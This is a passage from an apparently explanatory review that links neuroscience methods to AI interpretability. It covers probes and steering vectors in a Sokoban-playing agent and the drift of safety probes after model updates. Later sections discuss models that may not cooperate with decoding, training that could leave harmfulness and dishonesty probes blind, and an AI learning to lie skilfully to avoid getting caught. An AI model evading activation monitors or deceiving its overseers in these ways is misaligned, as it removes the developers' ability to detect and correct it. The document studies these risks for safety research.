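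The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be accurate without finding any plan. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Averaged over the four directions, probes on the middle layer scored 0.92 out of 1 for box pushes and 0.82 for the agent's own steps. Probes that saw only the board scored below 0.1. With a patch of nine squares instead of one, the board probes reached 0.41 and 0.35, while the probes on the agent's state improved only slightly. The network therefore keeps most of its information about a square at that square's position, and this information goes well beyond what a linear probe can get from the nearby board.

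The agent's plan is more like a map covered in arrows than a list of coming moves, such as "left in two steps". Probes for such a list did only a little better than probes given the board.

When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions better. Bush and colleagues also built puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

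In examples that the researchers picked, the agent's planned routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. Some ran into an obstacle, and the agent replaced them with longer ones. But when the researchers opened a shortcut by removing a wall partway through a game, the agent sometimes kept to the route it had already planned.

### Sending the agent the long way round

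Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these arrows by changing them. They used a probe's direction for a label as a steering vector and added it to the state at a chosen square.

They designed two types of puzzle, each with a short route and a long one, and made 200 versions of each type. In one type the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" direction to squares along the short route at every step. They also added the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with directions of similar length from untrained, random probes.

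| Layer edited | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random probe | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often when the agent only had to walk, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. The clearest evidence comes from box pushing in layer 3, where the trained directions worked about 20 times as often as the random ones.

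Weak edits did not change the plan, and very strong ones made the agent fail. Bush and colleagues attribute these failures to activity outside the agent's normal range.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of another 200 blocked-corridor puzzles unless it had time to wait. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the first box out of the way, let it solve some without waiting. The best edit depended on the layer.

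### Signals that predict a move without controlling it

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a separately trained DRC agent with 1.29 million parameters. They used difficult standard puzzles instead of specially designed ones, and edited the plan only at the square that held the box, target or agent in question. Their edit adds just enough of a probe's direction *p* to raise its score, *p*·*x*, to a chosen level *α*:

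*x* + max(0, *α* − *p*·*x*) *p*/|*p*|².

If *α* is 30, the edit raises a score of 12 to 30 and leaves a score above 30 unchanged. For the probes that predict directions, the researchers also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

The table compares how well four probes predicted the agent's behaviour with how often editing along their directions changed that behaviour as intended. The agent tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box against a wall, so the last column counts a success if the researchers could produce any alternative that did not obviously trap a box.

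| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's steps but gave even less control. As with areas MT and LIP in the monkeys, the signals that best predict behaviour are not reliably the ones that drive it.

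The agent-step probe had only a weak effect, whereas Bush and colleagues rerouted the agent's walking more than 90% of the time. Differences between the tests may explain this. Bush and colleagues edited many squares at once, in puzzles where the agent had to choose between two paths before it reached any boxes. On an ordinary puzzle, the agent's steps often follow from the box it is about to push, so changing only the planned step may have little effect.

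When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, it usually formed and followed a better one. They suspect this was partly because they had edited only one square and left the old plan in place around it. The agent also receives the whole board as input at every step, so it can recompute a route from that input, much as the looped transformer Huginn did with its answers.

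Reading the plan also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. It had apparently learned to do this when it needed more time to plan. During these circles, the F1 score of its box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

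### From probes to single channels

A probe combines many numbers, and some of them may accompany the plan without being part of it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the numbers separately. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the values of one of these numbers across all the squares form a map called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. They found 20 that mark where boxes will go, 10 that mark where the agent will go, and 29 that combine several directions. They could not interpret 21 others.

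They then erased what chosen channels carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 route channels cut the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

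Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. The success rate for the agent's own steps improved much more, from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes put some weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. They also note that the agent-step channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that their test included moments when it was pushing one.

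With the channels identified, the researchers could see in the network's weights how it builds a route:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets on the board and switch on short pieces of route beside them.
2. Others extend each piece square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker weights let the route turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it.
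4. If two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Growing a route from both ends saves time. If each end advances one square per tick, an eight-square route takes four ticks instead of eight. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as expected from the fourth step. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

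The studies differ on whether this process is a search. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that works from both ends and evaluates its plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the agent gives each plan a value and picks the highest, though its researchers had low confidence in that negative result. The competition between channels selects a route without adding up its steps. The route that connects to the target first, usually the shorter one, generally wins. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

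### Why this agent is easy to read

Sokoban's board lines up with the network's layout, so researchers know which numbers belong to which square. Orderly maps in the cortex help with microstimulation in the same way. Bush and colleagues point out that other networks, such as some that control simulated robots, are unlikely to be organised by location. For those networks, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once and might need nonlinear probes.

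The researchers also chose in advance which concept to look for, and the rules of Sokoban make where each box will go an obvious candidate. In a less familiar task, a failed probe might mean only that they had picked the wrong concept. Even in Sokoban, an arrow shows which way a box will move but not what the agent is trying to achieve, which the researchers already knew from the rewards.

Bush and colleagues could also read and change plans in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and had early success with probes in a simple version of Pac-Man. They found similar plans in a Sokoban network with no recurrence, which refined its plan from layer to layer. So although the methods work on a recurrent network, their success in Sokoban may be due more to the game than to the recurrence.

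### States that settle into cycles

A study of a wider range of agents suggests how such networks respond to perturbation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained several kinds of recurrent network, including Mamba, on mazes and simple video games. Each agent played the same level repeatedly from the start, but kept its state between attempts so it could use what it had learned.

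Once an agent had settled on a way to play a level, its state followed the same closed loop on every attempt. Nearby states moved towards the loop, which makes it a type of attractor called a limit cycle. The researchers tested this by running pairs of games with a tiny difference between them and averaging log(*δ*(*t*+1)/*δ*(*t*)), where *δ* is the distance between the two runs. The average was negative for trained agents, so the runs converged, and positive for untrained networks.

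Li and colleagues also added random noise to the agents' states. In the mazes and many of the video games, the state soon returned to its loop. In Bossfight and Bigfish it wandered for much longer, and only some of the examples showed signs of settling again. In both games the agent has to keep reacting to moving enemies or prey, so its input repeats less regularly. The researchers plot these recoveries but give no overall success rate. A return to the loop doesn't prove that a network selectively corrects errors, since noise in a Mamba layer fades anyway.

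A network can also settle into the wrong stable loop. The researchers started one maze network from 100,000 random states and fed it the same repeating observations each time. Most of the loops it settled into produced actions that did not match those observations. In a real maze, such actions would have taken the agent somewhere else and changed what it saw. A large enough push might therefore leave a network in a stable state that no longer suits its surroundings.

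In another experiment, Li and colleagues steered an agent that normally took about 250 steps to explore a maze and settle on a route. They gave it a state from a run that had already settled, keeping only the directions most closely related to the route and randomising the rest. It then typically settled in about 50 steps. When they randomised just those directions and kept everything else, the speedup disappeared. The edit did not have to be repeated, probably because it put the agent close to a loop that its own dynamics would maintain.

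## What differs between a brain and an artificial network

Researchers can record all the activity in an artificial network, but only a small sample of the neurons in a brain. However, people with brain implants help researchers decode their activity, and researchers can't count on an artificial network to do the same. Differences like these make artificial networks easier to read and steer in some ways and harder in others, and they determine which results from the brain carry over to AI.

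### What complete access adds

Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience" because researchers can measure every unit and connection in a network and edit or delete any of them.

Researchers can also repeat a run of an artificial network exactly. If a push raises the firing of a neuron in a brain by 2 spikes per second, and the rate varies between trials with a standard deviation of 10, an experimenter would need about 450 trials with the push and 450 without it for the effect to be three times its standard error. In software, a researcher can run the same input once with the push and once without it, and the whole difference is the effect of the push.

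Gradients save even more work, because one backward pass through a network computes how a tiny change in each activation would affect a chosen output. Chettih and Harvey had to measure such effects in mice by stimulating one neuron at a time. The Jacobian lens consists of averaged gradients, so nobody could build one for a brain. Edits to a network are also exact, whereas even holographic stimulation fails to activate many of the neurons it targets.

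Mineault and colleagues note that much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to get around noisy, partial recordings, a problem that AI researchers don't have. But a complete recording still needs interpreting, because most units in language models, like many neurons in higher brain areas, respond to a mixture of things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units respond to a single concept. They also point out that deleting the units involved in an unwanted behaviour may not remove it, because the network has other ways to produce it.

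### A chip that neuroscience methods could not explain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system they could fully access and whose workings were already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, running three video games, and analysed it as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

In one test, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors perform simple operations that are not specific to any game, so a naive experimenter would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel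 on the screen, although they do not control brightness directly. The methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too quickly from a chip to a brain. A small team designed the chip, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Their measure of behaviour, whether a game starts, was also crude because it reveals little about what the chip computes. He et al. argue that circuit experiments can establish causes, but that researchers also need to break down the behaviour carefully and work out the procedure behind it.

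Tests on artificial networks have since been more encouraging. Mineault and colleagues describe a study of units in an image classifier that seemed to detect curves. The researchers measured how the units responded to curves at different angles, then wrote the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main findings. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from the Sokoban agent's weights how routes grow, and removing particular connections had the effect they expected. Both groups had a good idea of what to look for, whereas Jonas and Kording deliberately worked without one. Their chip study is therefore a better argument against applying standard methods blindly than against trying to understand networks.

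### Labels without a cooperative user

The best brain decoders, including T15's, depend on users who want them to work. An AI may have no reason to help, and may have a reason not to if its aims conflict with its developers'. BCIs also mostly decode movement, where experimenters often know the right answer. Safety researchers want to know what a system believes and what it is trying to do, and they may have no right answers to train on in the cases that matter most.

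Researchers can label some beliefs without any cooperation by giving a model statements they know to be true or false, and they can collect more labels this way than any patient could provide. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports results for truth probes trained on a million labels from OLMo-3, a family of open language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the probes' error fell from 0.286 early in the model's training to 0.111 in the finished base model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it reached 0.072. At least for truth, larger and better-trained models were easier to read.

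A truth probe doesn't reveal a model's aim, though. If a probe indicates that a model represents its answer as false, the model might be lying, or it might be writing fiction or playing a role the user requested. To explain deception, He and colleagues would look for a model's representations of both the true state of the world and the intention to deceive.

Labels can also match something simpler than the researcher intended. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on a set of prompts called XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones with the same alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a person and another how to kill a Python process (a running program). AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, and choice probability is the same measure applied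 to a neuron's firing. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

On prompts from a different source, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

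A BCI user can notice a decoder's mistakes and adapt in ways that make it more accurate. Training could instead make a network harder for a probe to read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to lower their scores on probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. In principle, a model's scores could fall because it behaves better, or because it represents the same thing in a way that the probe misses. The scores from a probe with fixed weights don't distinguish these cases. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers updated the probes after each change to the model, but this required labelled examples.

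### Concepts without human names

Choosing labels also requires knowing which concepts to look for, and an AI may use some that people have no words for. In Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), Byrnes said he would love to understand an AI's thoughts in full detail but was pessimistic about being able to. Learning algorithms tend to produce models with millions, billions or trillions of unlabelled parameters, and nobody can tell what a model is thinking just by looking at its parameters.

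Byrnes expects this problem to be severe in a brain-like AI, because such a system would keep inventing concepts of its own as it learned. He compares judging its thoughts to judging a chess champion's play from a list of the connections in the champion's brain. Speed would be another obstacle, because a brain-like AI might have about ten thoughts per second at human speed, and Byrnes expects it to run 10 to 100 times faster.

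One reader replied that the brain's steering subsystem works despite the same problem. The hypothalamus and brainstem can't interpret a chess player's plans. But in Byrnes's theory, other circuits, which he calls "thought assessors", learn to use activity in the cortex to predict the things that the steering subsystem does respond to, such as food or pain. People could train an AI's thought assessors to predict outcomes that people understand. Byrnes agreed and revised his argument to account for thought assessors.

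A thought assessor works like a decoder that gets its labels from later events. If a plan leads to something sweet, the taste is the label for the neural activity that came before it. The circuit can learn to predict sweetness from that activity even if nobody could name the concepts it represents. It can also adjust if the neural code drifts, as long as new labels keep arriving. This is a good argument against the claim that people must translate an AI's thoughts before they can influence it.

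The reply is weaker for honesty, because no signal reliably follows a lie. Programmers can label only the lies they catch, so an assessor trained on those labels might learn to predict getting caught rather than lying. Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for getting caught would make it a more skilful liar. The brain's steering subsystem doesn't always determine what a person does either. Byrnes points out that many people with a normal sex drive choose to be celibate.

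### Probes after a model update

A network with frozen weights doesn't drift as the cortex does, because the same input and starting state will produce the same activity a year later. The activity may still change if users start to ask about different things, but a probe faces a bigger risk when developers update the model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes trained on two language models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. When the weights were stored less precisely to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and in about 14% it ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all the updates.

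Tsatsos found much less damage. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. On XSTest, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The two studies are more consistent than they look, because Duan's probes were also most robust on XSTest, with large drops in only 8% of tests. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan included six fixed layers.

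Probes can keep working even when the direction they read has turned. In Tsatsos's study, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule for a rotating code, a fixed decoder should keep 87% of its signal after a turn of 30 degrees. After distillation, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between the classes, more than the rule predicts for their rotations. Part of each rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

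Three other studies measured how similar a direction was before and after training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for whether a model represents its situation as a test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) refitted truth probes after fine-tuning models to play 30 characters. *Capsule Lens* (2026) followed many concepts through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives their results as angles. The studies used different models and methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

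| Source | Change to the model | Angle between old and new directions |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | from one post-trained version to another | under 4° |
| *Capsule Lens* | 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 11° to 15° |
| *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* | fine-tuning to play a character | about 14° |
| Tsatsos | from a base model to a chat or distilled model | 17° to 35° |
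| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | from a base model to post-trained versions | 34° to 44° |

A probe can fail in practice even when its AUC is stable, because AUC measures only how the probe ranks prompts, and raising an alarm also requires a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept those thresholds fixed through updates to public models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these cases.

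This resembles the baseline shifts that pulled T5's cursor to one side. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising all of them by 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking of the prompts doesn't change. A repair similar to the one for the cursor, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first part of the study.

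### Realigning a probe with the old model

When a probe's direction no longer fits a new version of a model, AI researchers who kept the old version can run the same prompts through both and fit a map from each new activation to its old counterpart. Neuroscientists can't do this, because they can't test a new stimulus on a brain as it was last month. Researchers who realign a BCI without labels have to match the overall shape of the activity. This method fails if the patterns for left and right have swapped places, a change that paired activations would make obvious.

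In a separate test, Duan used such maps to repair all 111 outdated probes without new labels. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. However, new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the models still held most of the information. Realignment did not solve the threshold problem. Shire and Kim found that maps fitted with ridge regression left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

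### Steering vectors after further training

Steering vectors can also keep working after a model changes substantially. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, made vectors for four traits, including "evil" and "sycophantic", at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of the main training run. Their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3, but early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. Later vectors generally had stronger effects.

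A similarity of 0.3 is far from chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the final vector is the direction that matters, a push of length 10 along an early vector moves the activity 3 units along the final vector and about 9.5 units perpendicular to it, which increases the risk of side effects. A baseline shift affects steering less than it affects a probe with a threshold, because it doesn't change the vector the researcher adds.

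Transfer is not always this successful. In a second model, Apertus, "evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improve mathematical reasoning kept between 28% and 74% of their benefit when researchers moved them between the reported pairs of related models.

### Networks that keep learning

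A brain-like AI would probably keep learning while in use, so the network its probes read would keep changing. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted to paired activations, restored them in all nine cases. A pure rotation accounted for only about half of the drift in these models, but for nearly all of the drift that Peters and colleagues saw across the mouse cortex.

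*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied networks that learned one task after another. With ordinary training, probe accuracy for an earlier task soon fell to just above zero, but some methods designed to limit forgetting kept it much higher. A linear map again recovered much of the detail, so the later tasks had not erased it.

A model's activations can drift without the model getting worse. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) followed a language model through seven rounds of training. In every condition, more than 96% of the squared drift came from changes in the activations' direction rather than their length. The condition with the most drift in activations for maths prompts also had the largest improvement in predicting reference maths text. The results come from one training run per method, so they could partly reflect chance.

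Fine-tuning can have nearly the opposite effect of drift in the cortex. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly, while the underlying representations drift slowly. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may therefore still contain much of what produced it.

In a BCI, the errors of label-free alignment can add up from day to day. With an artificial network, researchers could avoid this by comparing each new version directly with a saved copy of the first one. But a map back to the first version can recover only what that version represented. If the network has since learned a new concept, neither the old copy nor the old probe has a counterpart to it. Realignment therefore addresses drift, but not Byrnes's worry about concepts that the AI invents.

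### Proposals for more readable networks

Mineault and colleagues evaluate seven ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, and only one of them is about interpretability. The others include copying the robustness of the senses, simulating brains, training AI on brain recordings and working out what the brain's learning optimises. Many of these depend on brain data, which are scarce. The computing power used for AI doubles in less than a year, while the number of neurons researchers can record grows much more slowly.

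For interpretability, Mineault and colleagues recommend methods that AI researchers have seldom tried, such as dynamical systems analysis and methods from connectomics, the mapping of neurons' connections. Results from recurrent networks support this advice. Chung and colleagues' analysis of how errors grow or shrink explains why some networks lose track of their state, and researchers learned how the Sokoban agent builds its routes by tracing its connections. But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas from neuroscience. They see more unexplored potential in bringing AI methods to neuroscience.

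They also suggest building networks that are easier to understand from the start, with separate modules, fewer active units or a spatial layout. A programmer can edit any unit precisely, so a spatial layout would help less with steering an artificial network than orderly maps help with microstimulation in the brain. It could still help with reading, as it did for the Sokoban agent.

Dingeto took a more direct approach and trained the network itself to stay readable. As the model learned to predict text, its weights were also adjusted to help small linear functions recover chosen information from its activations. In a language model with 160 million parameters, this information was whether particular words were present. With 64 such words, newly trained probes had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. There was no detectable loss in the model's ability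 to predict text.

No experimenter could retrain a brain in this way. But the method needs correct labels for whatever it is meant to keep readable. Such labels are easy to get for words in a text but much harder for a system's aims.
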